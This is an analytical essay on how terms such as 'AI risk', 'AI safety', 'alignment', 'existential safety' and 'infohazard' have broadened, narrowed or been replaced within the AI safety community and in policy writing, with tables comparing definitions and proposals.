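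Dai also complained that the phrase reminded people of a physics experiment that might blow up the planet, so AI researchers could assume their work was harmless as long as it was unlikely to destroy the Earth at once. If he was right, the narrow meaning was already misleading people about which danger to fear.

### One phrase, several groups of speakers

Over the next few years, researchers may have come to use the term even more narrowly. In 2020 Shah had the impression that listeners now took it to mean technical accidents, whatever it had once meant. Barnett suspected this was because people had changed how they presented the problem. He quoted a quantum-computing expert who had warmed to the "AI-risk folks" once they began publishing papers with approachable problems. Policy writers, meanwhile, were using the term more broadly. By 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe were applying it to car crashes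 and faked videos.

Barnett's norm does not seem to have caught on even at LessWrong. The site's *AI Risk* page, last edited in November 2022, defines this subject label for posts as "analysis of the risks associated with building powerful AI systems". The definition uses neither of Barnett's adjectives and omits Dai's condition that the risk be existential, although the word "powerful" presumably excludes most hiring software. The posts under the label are more pessimistic than the definition. Several argue that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous for humanity, while one only collects examples of AI systems that followed their instructions literally but defeated the purpose.

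In 2023 the fear of extinction reached people who had never visited the site. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) observed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that it had spread to leading publications, the British prime minister's office and a White House strategy document. Their article answered a public statement in which prominent AI technologists made clear which risk they meant, writing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority.

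A 2024 introduction for general readers in The Texas Orator explains that "AI risk" can mean ordinary risks such as economic disruption, crime and inequality, or existential risk, and covers only the existential kind. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar division in public debate, between extinction by a superintelligent machine and "mild AI risks" such as unemployment. Arena's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* describes a dispute over which kind of risk should come first, between people who fear extermination or widespread harm by malicious users and people who worry about misinformation and discrimination today. That division groups harm by terrorists with harm by rogue machines, so it resembles Dai's limit by severity more than Barnett's limit by cause.

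Official and academic lists often have no such division. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists its categories alphabetically, so "Control", which covers AI systems that act against human interests, comes just before democracy and discrimination, with the economy and the environment further down. Nothing in the headings shows that some people expect one of these risks to end in extinction.

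Terms for the most severe risks may also have expanded somewhat. One critic of a policy report complained that groups trying to influence governments had begun to conflate catastrophic and existential risks, even though humanity could recover from a catastrophe.

People therefore use "AI risk" today for much milder dangers than Dai and Shulman did, but this doesn't show that the old meaning has expanded. The phrase consists of two common words, and someone who has never heard of LessWrong can combine them as easily as "fire risk" or "flood risk". A bank's compliance officer who writes a memo on AI risk probably means just what the words say. If she came up with the phrase herself, she had no narrow meaning to expand, and her term is a separate one with the same spelling. "Bullying" is different, because almost everyone who uses it learned it from earlier users. For "AI risk", nobody appears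 to have traced who learned it from whom. Barnett could fairly have asked people who took the phrase from LessWrong to keep its meaning there, but not a compliance officer who came up with it herself.

### Fearnley and Habli on "safety"

Fearnley and Habli have made the most thorough attempt to trace an expansion, though of the related word "safety". They argue that "safety", as people apply it to AI, has undergone concept creep both to new kinds of harm and to milder ones.

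They take their baseline from safety science, the engineering discipline that deals with the safety of systems such as aircraft, cars and nuclear power stations. Under its dominant definition, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Since engineers can rarely remove risk altogether, somebody has to judge how much is acceptable for a particular machine in a particular use. Only harms to human health, property and the environment count. For health, engineers considered physical injury, psychological trauma and the overload that a cluttered cockpit display can cause in a pilot.

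Fearnley and Habli chose this baseline partly because many writers describe AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. Industrial standards also use it, including IEC 61508, which governs electronic safety systems. The baseline therefore already affects machines that companies are now adding AI to. It is also fairly clear.

Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep in the addition of systemic injustice and existential risk. Their evidence about injustice comes largely from official and policy documents. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit sorted dangers into misuse, loss of control and societal harms, the last of which included bias and labour market disruption. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, treated systemic discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, urged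 the government to adopt an "expansive" definition. It listed accidents, misuse and structural harms, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had, and added "upstream" harms such as poor labour practices in the making of AI. Fearnley and Habli say that safety engineers had considered injustice before, but had treated it as peripheral.

On existential risk, Fearnley and Habli quote people who identify AI safety with the survival or freedom of humanity. The European Network for AI Safety describes the field as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI, and Ngo worried in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Fearnley and Habli therefore count existential risk, the meaning Yudkowsky wanted to protect from expansion, as one of the expansions.

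The vertical creep, a lowering of the threshold for harm, concerns health. The engineers' definition covered trauma but not low spirits. After chatbots began to hold long, intimate conversations, researchers reported distress and dependence among regular users, and some proposed that safety tests should cover emotional wellbeing. Others wanted the tests to cover offensive language. Fearnley and Habli see the same lowering of the threshold in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. They attribute it partly to concern for vulnerable users, who may be seriously hurt by an effect that most people would shrug off.

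Fearnley and Habli explain both kinds of creep mainly by changes in technology. Older machines, such as railway signals, followed fixed rules in a closed setting, so the harm they could do was limited and didn't include effects like loneliness. They also mention growing sensitivity to risk, and they call the scope of "safety" inherently political because it helps decide who gets money and whom governments consult.

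They think that the expansion has done some good. Engineers who look for more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how one harm feeds another, or how a remedy for one makes another worse. The expansion may also improve the "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When "safe" can mean several things, developers have to write down which harms their argument covers, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. Barnett expected a broad term to make discussion less clear, but here it would make developers be more explicit. This only works where somebody insists on a safety case, however. In a press release, a company can call its system "safe" without specifying which harms it means.

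They consider quarrels within the field the most important drawback. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Because existential risk now comes under the same heading, people also associate researchers who build reliable systems with longtermism, and those researchers dislike it. A very broad concept can also hide trade-offs. If fairness is part of safety, it is harder to say that a developer gave up some safety to make a system fairer.

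Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They write that the concept becomes useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but that a definition tied too closely to traditional engineering would miss many real harms. They ask writers to say explicitly what they mean by safety. In effect, they want writers to define the term in each document but do not ask them to agree on a definition.

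Fearnley and Habli's evidence shows less change over time than the word "creep" suggests. They compare an engineers' definition with statements by AI researchers, officials and campaigners, nearly all from 2020 or later. In a footnote they acknowledge that they are considering a shift in context, from safety in general to AI safety, as well as a change over time. The engineers and Ngo may have meant different things all along. To show creep within AI safety, Fearnley and Habli would need documents from its early years. According to Albergotti, the people who used the name "AI safety" then were mostly worried about catastrophe.

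It is also doubtful that existential risk lies outside their baseline. Death is plainly a harm to human health, so a machine that killed everybody would be unsafe by even the narrowest engineering standard. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk includes more than death, such as the loss of people's power to shape their own lives, and that it is speculative and long-term. Losing that power may well be a new kind of harm. But "speculative" and "long-term" describe how uncertain and distant a harm is, not what kind it is, and a discipline that defines risk by likelihood and severity already has a place for improbable disasters.

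### Three starting points

The table shows what counts as an expansion of "AI risk" when the starting definition is extinction caused by AI (Muehlhauser), technical accidents (Barnett) or physical harm (the engineers). In the engineers' column, "AI risk" means the risk of harms that count in safety science. Barnett's column is based on the assumptions that nobody intended the harm and that an accident can be mild, though he never settled whether it can.

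| Case | Extinction | Technical accidents | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badly designed AI system kills everyone | Covered | Covered | Expansion, for Fearnley and Habli |
| Terrorists use AI to kill everyone | Covered | Expansion | Expansion, if existential risk is one |
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Expansion | Covered | Covered |
| Hiring software unfairly rejects women | Expansion | Covered | Expansion |
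| A chatbot leaves a user mildly anxious | Expansion | Covered | Expansion |
| A data centre pollutes a river in normal operation | Expansion | Expansion | Covered |

Every case is covered on at least one baseline, so someone can show that the term has grown to include it, or that it hasn't, by choosing the baseline. Only the machine that kills everyone could be covered on all three baselines, and only if Fearnley and Habli are wrong to treat it as an addition.

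Barnett feared that "AI risk" would come to mean almost anything, but the column for technical accidents shows that his own phrase covers the hiring software and the anxious user unless he adds a minimum severity. This matters in practice because the Ada Lovelace Institute listed discriminatory hiring algorithms among accidental harms, alongside car crashes. Dai's limit excludes both the hiring software and the anxious user.

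Extinction, or catastrophe on that scale, is the strongest candidate for the baseline meaning of "AI risk". Muehlhauser used the phrase as a title for such dangers, and Dai and Shulman argued over it within a few months. The case for technical accidents as the baseline rests on impressions that Shah and Barnett had eight years later, and physical harm is a baseline for a different word. Public use of the phrase has since expanded from extinction to much milder harms. Including malicious use doesn't expand the meaning if that use could kill everyone, so Dai was right about that, though the 2012 argument was about uploads and provides little direct evidence about terrorists.

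### Longer lists and new topics

The largest catalogue of AI risks is *The AI Risk Repository*, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024). They searched the literature for documents that classify AI risks, extracted every risk each document listed, and sorted them under common headings. They began with 43 documents and had added another 22 by March 2025, bringing the total to 1,612 risks from 65 classifications.

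| Domain | Share of listed risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 26% | 75% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% |

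The central fear on LessWrong, that AI systems will pursue their own goals against ours, accounts for 7% of the entries, although nearly half of the documents mention it. Slattery and colleagues also classified 34% of the entries as intentional, 35% as unintentional and the rest as unclear, based on how each document presented the risk. At least a third of the catalogue therefore falls outside Barnett's definition.

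This is good evidence that people who classify AI risks now do so broadly, but poor evidence that the meaning of "AI risk" has changed. Slattery and colleagues added documents to their list, which would make it grow even if every author had meant the same thing by the term. The total also counts similar dangers many times. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, for example, appear in 63% of the documents and account for about 6% of the entries, or nearly a hundred. And since the search was for classifications of AI risk in general, it was bound to find a wide range of risks.

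No single document uses the term as widely as the whole collection might suggest. Slattery and colleagues divide their seven domains into 24 subdomains, of which the average document mentions eight and the broadest 19. They also found that authors used labels such as "privacy" and "existential risks" inconsistently. If they had compared early classifications with recent ones and found that a typical author now covers more subdomains, that would have been better evidence of expansion than the figure of 1,612.

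Even then, "AI risk" might apply to more events because AI now contributes to more of them, not because the term's meaning has changed. Entomologists describe new species of beetle every year without changing what "beetle" means. Shulman excluded biological disasters from AI risk in 2012, but he was thinking of biotechnology in its own right. If an AI system helps somebody design a pathogen, the resulting epidemic can count as a danger "caused by AI" under the definition he would have used then. Fearnley and Habli appeal to technology, and it may explain much of what they call creep without any change in the concept.

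A change of topic can also look like a change of meaning. One group of researchers examined 884 posts under LessWrong's "AI risk" and "alignment" labels from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They read a sample and found two ways of discussing risk. "Abstract" posts were about future machines that might wipe us out by acting on their own, like the imaginary AI that turns the planet into paperclips, while "tangible" posts were about present systems and the people who might use them to write malware or build bombs. The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences for each type and used a computer to classify every post by which set it resembled more. On a test sample of 40 posts, the computer's classifications matched the ones the researchers had agreed on 85% of the time.

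The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it. The researchers thought this count overstated the change because most posts mixed the two types. Their more cautious analysis, which dropped the posts that were hardest to classify by computer, still showed a moderate shift (0.41 of a standard deviation). A smaller and less certain shift followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Part of the effect may be due to vocabulary, because at least one example sentence for tangible risk named ChatGPT, and posts written before ChatGPT existed could not match it in that respect.

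If the shift was real, it means that LessWrong's users gave more of their attention to malicious use, not that "AI risk" gained a broader meaning. Newspapers likewise write more about influenza in winter without changing what "disease" means. The posts from before ChatGPT are better evidence about meaning. More than a quarter of them were already of the tangible type, so people seem to have been filing malicious use under these labels before the supposed expansion. That supports Dai, although some of those posts may have carried only the "alignment" label. The two types of post also did not come from separate groups of people. When the researchers counted every post, however doubtful its classification, 94% of authors had written both types.

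A term can also expand to cover a new kind of case and then be used mostly for that case. Fearnley and Habli count the arrival of existential risk as an expansion of "safety". They also quote *AI safety for everyone* (2025), in which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh complain that discussion of AI safety has come to concentrate on existential risk, perhaps at the expense of decades of engineering work on reliable systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the same change as a loss of breadth, and both descriptions can be accurate.

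### How linguists measure breadth

Vylomova, Haslam, Baes and others who study concept creep measure the breadth of a word. They collect sentences that contain the word and have a computer turn each use into a list of numbers, so that uses in similar contexts get similar lists. They then calculate the average distance between the lists. If that distance grows from one decade to the next, people are using the word in a wider range of contexts.

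To show the arithmetic, suppose someone in 2012 writes three sentences: "AI risk threatens the human future", "An arms race would increase AI risk" and "Few donors think about AI risk". Real systems use hundreds of numbers for each sentence, but suppose ours uses two and gives (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28). To compare two sentences, we multiply their first numbers, multiply their second numbers, and add the results. (This simple rule works because the squares of the numbers in each pair add up to 1.) For the sentences about the human future and the arms race, that gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. A sentence compared with itself scores 1, so the distance between these two is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

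Now suppose that in 2025 an insurer's sentence, "Our policy covers AI risk in delivery vans", replaces the one about donors and has the value (0, 1).

| Invented example | Future and arms race | Future and third sentence | Arms race and third sentence | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, third sentence about donors | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.10 |
| 2025, third sentence about vans | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.53 |

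The measured breadth has risen fivefold, but it's possible that nobody in the example has changed what they mean by "AI risk". The people who worry about humanity's future write as they did before, and the insurer may have put the two words together without having heard of those people. An investigator would have to measure each group separately to tell whether the term's meaning has broadened or a new group has started using it.

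The average distance can also stay the same when a phrase acquires an entirely different use. If all three sentences in 2025 were about insurance, they might lie as close together as the 2012 sentences did, and the breadth would still be 0.10. Researchers therefore need to check whether the centre of the cluster has moved as well as whether the cluster has spread. And because the numbers reflect everything in a sentence, a phrase will seem to broaden merely because people discuss it in more settings, such as parliaments and law courts. Comparing it with a phrase like "AI research" would help, because if that phrase had broadened just as much over the same years, the most likely explanation would be that people now talk about AI in more settings.

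Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for "AI risk" or "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli cite work by Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam for the claim that desirable concepts such as safety can creep as harmful ones do, but their own case rests on quotations. The LessWrong study came closer because it had already turned 884 posts into numbers, but it compared each post with model sentences rather than comparing uses of "AI risk" with one another. The same method, applied to the phrase in LessWrong posts, newspapers and company reports from 2012 onwards, could show whether its meaning widened among people who had once used it narrowly. If it widened only in the company reports, a norm on LessWrong would probably have made no difference.

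## New and narrowed terms tried by AI safety researchers

Barnett's norm for "AI risk" was never properly tried, but researchers in the same community have coined, narrowed or tried to control the use of several related terms. Written records show who proposed each change, what they hoped to prevent, who adopted it and whether the confusion stopped. This evidence is anecdotal, with no comparison to similar terms that researchers left alone, and most reports of what caught on come from people who preferred one word to another.

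### From "AI safety" to "notkilleveryoneism"

People who try to keep AI from destroying humanity have renamed their work several times. An early name was "Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky's organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used for a machine that acts benevolently towards humans. One of those involved later recalled that this name made the whole problem sound like a matter of giving a machine good values, so MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced a blander word, "alignment". Others used "AI safety". On Krueger's account, that term made the concern respectable from about 2015 by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk.

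By then "alignment" already had at least two meanings. Yudkowsky had used it, on a page that seems to date from 2015, for the whole topic of how to develop very advanced machines so that running them leads to good outcomes. In April 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano published a much narrower definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If the system buys you apples because it believes you like them, but you would rather have had oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to do what you want. He wanted to separate a machine's motives from its competence, and both from the question of what people ought to want.

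Dai objected that the word had been broader from the start, much as he later argued against Barnett. He thought that Christiano had given it a second meaning, probably without intending to, and that everyone should go back to the original one. Christiano's definition also leaves out the danger that a well-meaning AI system talks its users into bad values, which Dai raised with Barnett too. Dai felt that using the word in the narrow sense meant agreeing that this danger mattered less. Christiano partly agreed, saying it was bad to use a definition to imply research priorities, and withdrew a remark that had done so.

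He disputed the history of the term. A 2014 MIRI paper called a system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, which is close to his own meaning. He adopted the word in 2017 because someone at MIRI suggested it to him by email. He thought Yudkowsky's definition was "extremely bad" because almost everyone believes their work helps AI produce good outcomes. He added that people who define a word that loosely can't complain when its meaning drifts. This is a fair point against anyone who wants to keep a broad definition but stop outsiders from using it.

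The argument did lead to one improvement. According to Dai, Christiano switched to "intent alignment" for his narrower meaning. The extra word shows which sense the speaker means, and people who use "alignment" broadly can keep doing so. A glossary for newcomers, AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, explains "intent alignment" just as Christiano would. But the term's meaning has begun to shift. Krueger's essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* defines it as "the AI behaves as intended", which leaves out the idea of trying. A system that means well but buys the wrong fruit would meet Christiano's definition but not this one. Elsewhere in the essay, Krueger insists that alignment concerns only what an AI system wants, so this definition was probably just loosely worded.

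Krueger had earlier asked people to reserve "alignment" for the narrow sense, in a short note posted by February 2023. He thought too many of his colleagues used the word as a new name for all work on preventing human extinction, and so came to assume that giving machines the right intentions would be enough. He asked them to imagine that everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter. Even if each person's new intelligence served that person faithfully, the world might still end within hours. He preferred the term "existential safety" for the larger problem of preventing extinction.

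The replies were sympathetic but pessimistic. One commenter expected people to shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which would again include topics such as self-driving cars. Another thought that no choice of word would help, because a mainstream word can reliably denote catastrophe only if catastrophe is a mainstream worry. Until then, this commenter argued, people will water down whatever term they are given. Later events give this some support. Fear of extinction reached a much wider public in 2023. Nobody had redefined "AI safety", but Krueger has since observed that people again use it as shorthand for existential safety, though it covers other concerns too.

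"Alignment" moved in the opposite direction, which Krueger attributes to the work becoming useful. GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned only to predict the next word of a text. A user who typed a list of English fruits with their French names could get it to supply "Pomme" for "Apple", but it did not follow plain instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to turn models like this into products that anyone could use. Researchers who had dismissed the problem as nonsense now worked on it every day, and to them "alignment" meant getting a language model to do what its users wanted. One of them recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." A definition probably could not have prevented this, because the newcomers had a problem that resembled Christiano's and took the name along with the methods.

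Krueger thinks that the loose use of "alignment" now causes five confusions:

- People treat a model that seems well-intentioned as one whose intentions somebody has verified.
- They call a model "aligned" as though alignment were all or nothing, when every model misbehaves sometimes.
- They take success with an obedient tool as evidence about an agent that they would have to trust with great power.
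- They assume that present methods will work on machines far cleverer than we are.
- They assume that a technical solution would by itself prevent disaster.

Krueger points out that all five make the situation look better than it is. If so, companies that sell AI have a reason to leave "alignment" vague. But he chose which five to list, and the word can also make the situation look worse than it is. Some users call a chatbot misaligned because it refuses to swear. One commenter observed that its engineers wanted it to refuse, so the refusal is a small success for alignment.

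*The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* lists six separate problems that different people call "the Alignment Problem", including how to stop AI agents from taking over and how to make their reasoning intelligible. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* proposes replacing the word with two terms: "aimability", which means getting an AI system to do what its owner or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", which means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Neither term appears in AISafety.info's glossary. *What Is AI Safety?*, a paper by philosophers, treats alignment work as one part of AI safety, while many LessWrong posts use "alignment" and "AI safety" almost interchangeably.

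"Existential safety" has done better. In May 2020, Krueger and Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), used it in the title of a long report, which CHAI announced in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). They also coined "prepotence" for a property weaker than superintelligence that could already threaten humanity's existence. Critch discussed the need for more precise concepts in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The institute later wrote its own definition of "existential safety", and the term has since appeared in the subtitle of an academic book chapter, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline: A History of AI Existential Safety*.

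The term "existential safety" also lets people say that it does not describe their work. When Krueger joined Britain's AI Safety Institute as a research director, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, was happy to call his own work AI safety but did not call it existential safety. If both had used only "AI safety", an outsider might have thought that they had the same worry.

Users of the new term "AI existential safety" do not quite agree on what it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) uses "existential" in the broad sense, with extinction only as an example. AISafety.info reports that people use the term for risks at the level of human extinction. A project to prevent a permanent AI-run dictatorship, in which billions of people survive, clearly belongs to the field under the institute's definition but may not under the usage AISafety.info reports.

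Yudkowsky and some others eventually took to calling their aim "AI notkilleveryoneism", a joke name, because they felt that every serious name came to be used for smaller dangers. The glossary gives the example of a Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

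This example counts against the idea that either definitions or plain language can solve the problem. The sentence that Blumenthal read out describes the danger in words he knew, without using "AI risk", "safety" or "alignment", and he still replaced that danger with one he found easier to believe in.

The term "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to confuse with concerns about jobs policy. Few people used it, but MIRI (2023) published a post about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The older word in brackets suggests that even MIRI's readers needed some explanation of the joke. A LessWrong commenter pointed out another drawback, which is that people who use the term imply that a misaligned AI system would kill literally everyone, and not all of them are confident of that. Such a system might leave some survivors or keep humanity alive under its control.

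An exact definition can mislead readers when it gives a familiar word an unusual meaning. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* follows Yudkowsky in calling an advanced AI system "safe" if the chance that its release will kill over a billion people is at most one in two. The reasoning is that anyone who could build a powerful system that met this standard could probably reduce the danger much further. Specifying a number of deaths and a probability prevents disputes about what "catastrophic" means. But the standard is far looser than the ordinary meaning of "safe", so a reader who met the word without the definition would be badly misled. The same post calls "alignment" a better name for the field than "safety", but predicts that it too will soon need replacing.

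### "AI accidents"

The 2017 proposal to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk" was meant to win over sceptics. They rejected "AI risk" because it made them think of superintelligent machines, although many of them were worried about smaller failures. If both sides talked about accidents, they could agree that accidents were bad and disagree only about how large they might become. The proposer's examples ranged from a self-driving car crash and a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner to a machine that turns the world into paperclips. An official who would be embarrassed to mention human extinction in a meeting could mention accidents, and the term would cover the largest ones unless somebody excluded them. The proposer added that engineers already talk this way, since they speak of preventing bridge collapses rather than "bridge risk".

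The proposal therefore limited the subject by cause, as Barnett did later, but deliberately set no limit on severity. This breadth made it appealing, but commenters thought it could also mislead people. AI researchers might gladly support accident prevention with cars in mind, and later find they had endorsed a programme about superintelligence. One commenter warned that this would end in a motte and bailey, with accident prevention as the modest claim and the extinction theory as the bold one. "You'll get fewer funny looks," he wrote, "but only by conflating and muddling the issues."

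Another critic feared that funding would go to the wrong work. Because robots often bump into things, he thought 90% of robotics could be labelled AI accident prevention, much as chemists had relabelled their work "nanotech" when nanotechnology was in fashion. The proposer replied that AI safety was unlikely to become attractive enough for this to matter, a prediction that now looks wrong given Britain's taskforce on large models. A third objection was that an accident is a departure from how a system normally works, whereas the fear on LessWrong was that a powerful machine would cause a disaster by doing exactly what its specification said.

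Someone suggested testing both phrases in the next survey of AI researchers. There is no record of such a test in the discussion, though one reader planned to try "AI accidents" on fellow public policy students.

"Accident" did spread, but as a category within "AI risk" rather than a replacement for it, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. The proposal may have contributed little to this, because Amodei and colleagues had already defined accidents in machine learning in 2016. In January 2023 Krueger, also a member of the community, objected that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses the people who caused it. He expected an AI catastrophe to come from developers who knew about the danger and accepted it for large personal gain. "Misuse" did not fit them either, because it suggests a villain who wanted the result.

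The people who answered Krueger disagreed about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with. Shah thought it assigned more blame than "structural risk" does, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example, since people call them accidents and still blame Boeing. Olivier Coutu said that road safety specialists were abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Rob Bensinger thought the main problem was that it sounds minor, since it can describe breaking a plate, while destroying a universe seems to need a stronger word.

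Steven Byrnes defended the distinction from experience. He wrote that newcomers tend to assume the danger is a person who wants everyone dead, even after he has told them 25 times that he means something else. Barnett described the same misunderstanding in 2020, so Byrnes had good reason to want a word for harm that nobody intended. He found Krueger's sense of "accident" bizarre, but promised to clarify the term in future in case other people understood it as Krueger did.

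By mid-May 2023, less than four months after Krueger's criticism, someone on the same site was proposing that everyone start calling the danger from unaligned AI a type of accident risk.

### "Infohazard" and its rivals

"Infohazard" is a useful comparison because it has a known origin and a published definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, for true information that could cause harm, regardless of who is harmed. The term covers both detailed instructions for a nuclear bomb and a spoiler for a novel you are halfway through. Bostrom also named many subtypes, including the "knowing-too-much hazard". For example, a woman in early modern Europe who knew about birth control ran a greater risk of being accused of witchcraft.

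Some people nevertheless began to use "infohazard" only for information that harms the person who learns it. If a biologist calls a paper an infohazard in Bostrom's sense, a colleague can safely read it but shouldn't pass it on. In the narrower sense, the colleague shouldn't read it.

One blogger proposed leaving "infohazard" to Bostrom and the biosecurity researchers who used it professionally, and calling information that harms the person who knows it a "cognitohazard". The blogger's example was learning that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of one's favourite sweets. "Cognitohazard" came from the SCP Foundation, a body of fiction that already used it in this sense. The post first recommended "memetic hazard", but a reader objected that this phrase better suited a different idea, which his research group was about to publish on, so the blogger replaced it throughout.

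Another reader, Will Bradshaw, then objected to the research group's plan. He said "memetic hazard" already had users, and a second meaning would cause confusion like that between the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. He added that everyone who works on information hazards eventually invents their own classification. The group's member became less inclined to use the phrase. This is the clearest success in any of these cases, and it came before either side had invested much in a word.

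Yudkowsky later proposed the reverse, keeping "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear and finding a new word for information that is harmful if many people know it. A cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials would be an example of the second kind. You might well benefit from knowing it, since you could sell it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had taken on mystical overtones that would carry over to ordinary secrets. His readers suggested "malinfo", "sociohazard" and "outfohazard", and his mind kept turning the last into "exfohazard".

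Commenters gave conflicting reports of whether the new terms caught on, though each may be right about the people they know. One, who had proposed "cognitohazard" a few years earlier, admitted that it had not caught on and had never come across "exfohazard" or anything like it. In this commenter's experience, people in biodefence still used "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense, and the sense Yudkowsky wanted to keep was quite uncommon, though usage in AI might be different. Another commenter used "exfohazard" a lot.

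Either proposal would have worked if everyone had adopted it. Because there are two, a listener who hears "infohazard" has to know which one the speaker follows, or whether the speaker has heard of either.

### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom also introduced the term "existential risk", in 2002, and his definition already covered more than extinction. After Toby Ord restated the definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020), a researcher published a guide asking people to keep to it rather than adopt a new term or meaning. The researcher asked them to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, as Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had recommended, and "global catastrophic risk" for the wider class of dangers that might seriously damage human well-being around the world. The researcher gave concept creep as one reason.

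The differences are large. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered with its prospects intact. A world permanently locked into a single fundamentalist religion would be one of Ord's existential catastrophes, even if nobody died. A donor who gives money to reduce "existential risk" and thinks only of extinction may be surprised that the money funds research on preventing permanent tyranny.

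The guide also advised writers to distinguish a risk from the catastrophe itself, using a published estimate as an example. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had assumed that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". If they meant a one in ten thousand chance of extinction, a hundred such pandemics would carry a total chance of about 1%. If they meant that one pandemic in ten thousand creates some chance of extinction, and that chance is 1%, the total would be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Critics thought the second reading implausible, since any global pandemic must carry at least a tiny risk of extinction, but they could not be certain which was meant, and a more careful choice of noun would have removed the ambiguity.

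People have followed the advice only in part. The Future of Life Institute still defines an existential catastrophe broadly in writing, but Krueger tells general readers that an existential risk is one that could destroy the world, "or specifically, cause human extinction". Dai noticed the cause of the problem when he recommended "AI x-safety" as a fallback for "alignment". He immediately added that the term covers cases in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential, and that those aren't literally existential.

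Newcomers therefore have to set aside the most natural reading of the word to understand Bostrom's definition. "Extinction" needs no such explanation, and the technologists who wanted to warn the public in 2023 chose it. The drawback is that their statement didn't mention tyranny or any other future that people might survive and still regret. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that leaves very little of humanity's potential. This excludes a disaster that destroys only half of it, but he deliberately sets no exact threshold, so writers who follow him faithfully can still disagree about whether a disaster that leaves a fifth qualifies.

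### New words, authority and a small community

The table sorts the main attempts by whether the reformers used a new term and whether the person who introduced the term supported the change.

| Attempt | New term? | Support from whoever introduced it | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alignment" for motives only | No | Disputed | Several senses remain |
| "Intent alignment" | New phrase from an old word | Yes | Fairly common; mostly one sense |
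| "AI existential safety" | New phrase from old words | Yes | Established; covers extinction alone or more |
| "AI notkilleveryoneism" | Yes | Yes | Clear, but a joke |
| "AI accidents" for "AI risk" | No | Not applicable | A category, with disputed overtones |
| "Infohazard" for harm to the knower | No | No | Both senses remain |
| "Exfohazard" and "cognitohazard" | One coined, one borrowed | Yes for "exfohazard" | Conflicting reports |
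| "Existential risk" kept apart from extinction | No | Yes, through his definition | People still run them together |

New terms seem to have kept their meanings better than old terms that people tried to narrow, but this is weak evidence for coining words because few people used the new ones. "Exfohazard" might have become as vague as "alignment" did if companies had built products around it. The most widely used new phrase, "AI existential safety", is also the one whose users disagree about what it covers. Terms that failed immediately would have left no record, so the table probably makes coining a word look easier than it is.

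"Intent alignment" is the most encouraging case for Barnett, though it does not support his definition. Christiano made himself clearer by adding an adjective to "alignment", a word whose use he could not control. Barnett had offered to do the same with "AI risk", but he also wanted the phrase on its own to carry the narrow meaning. Christiano had originally used "alignment" in a similar way, and that set off an argument that was still going years later.

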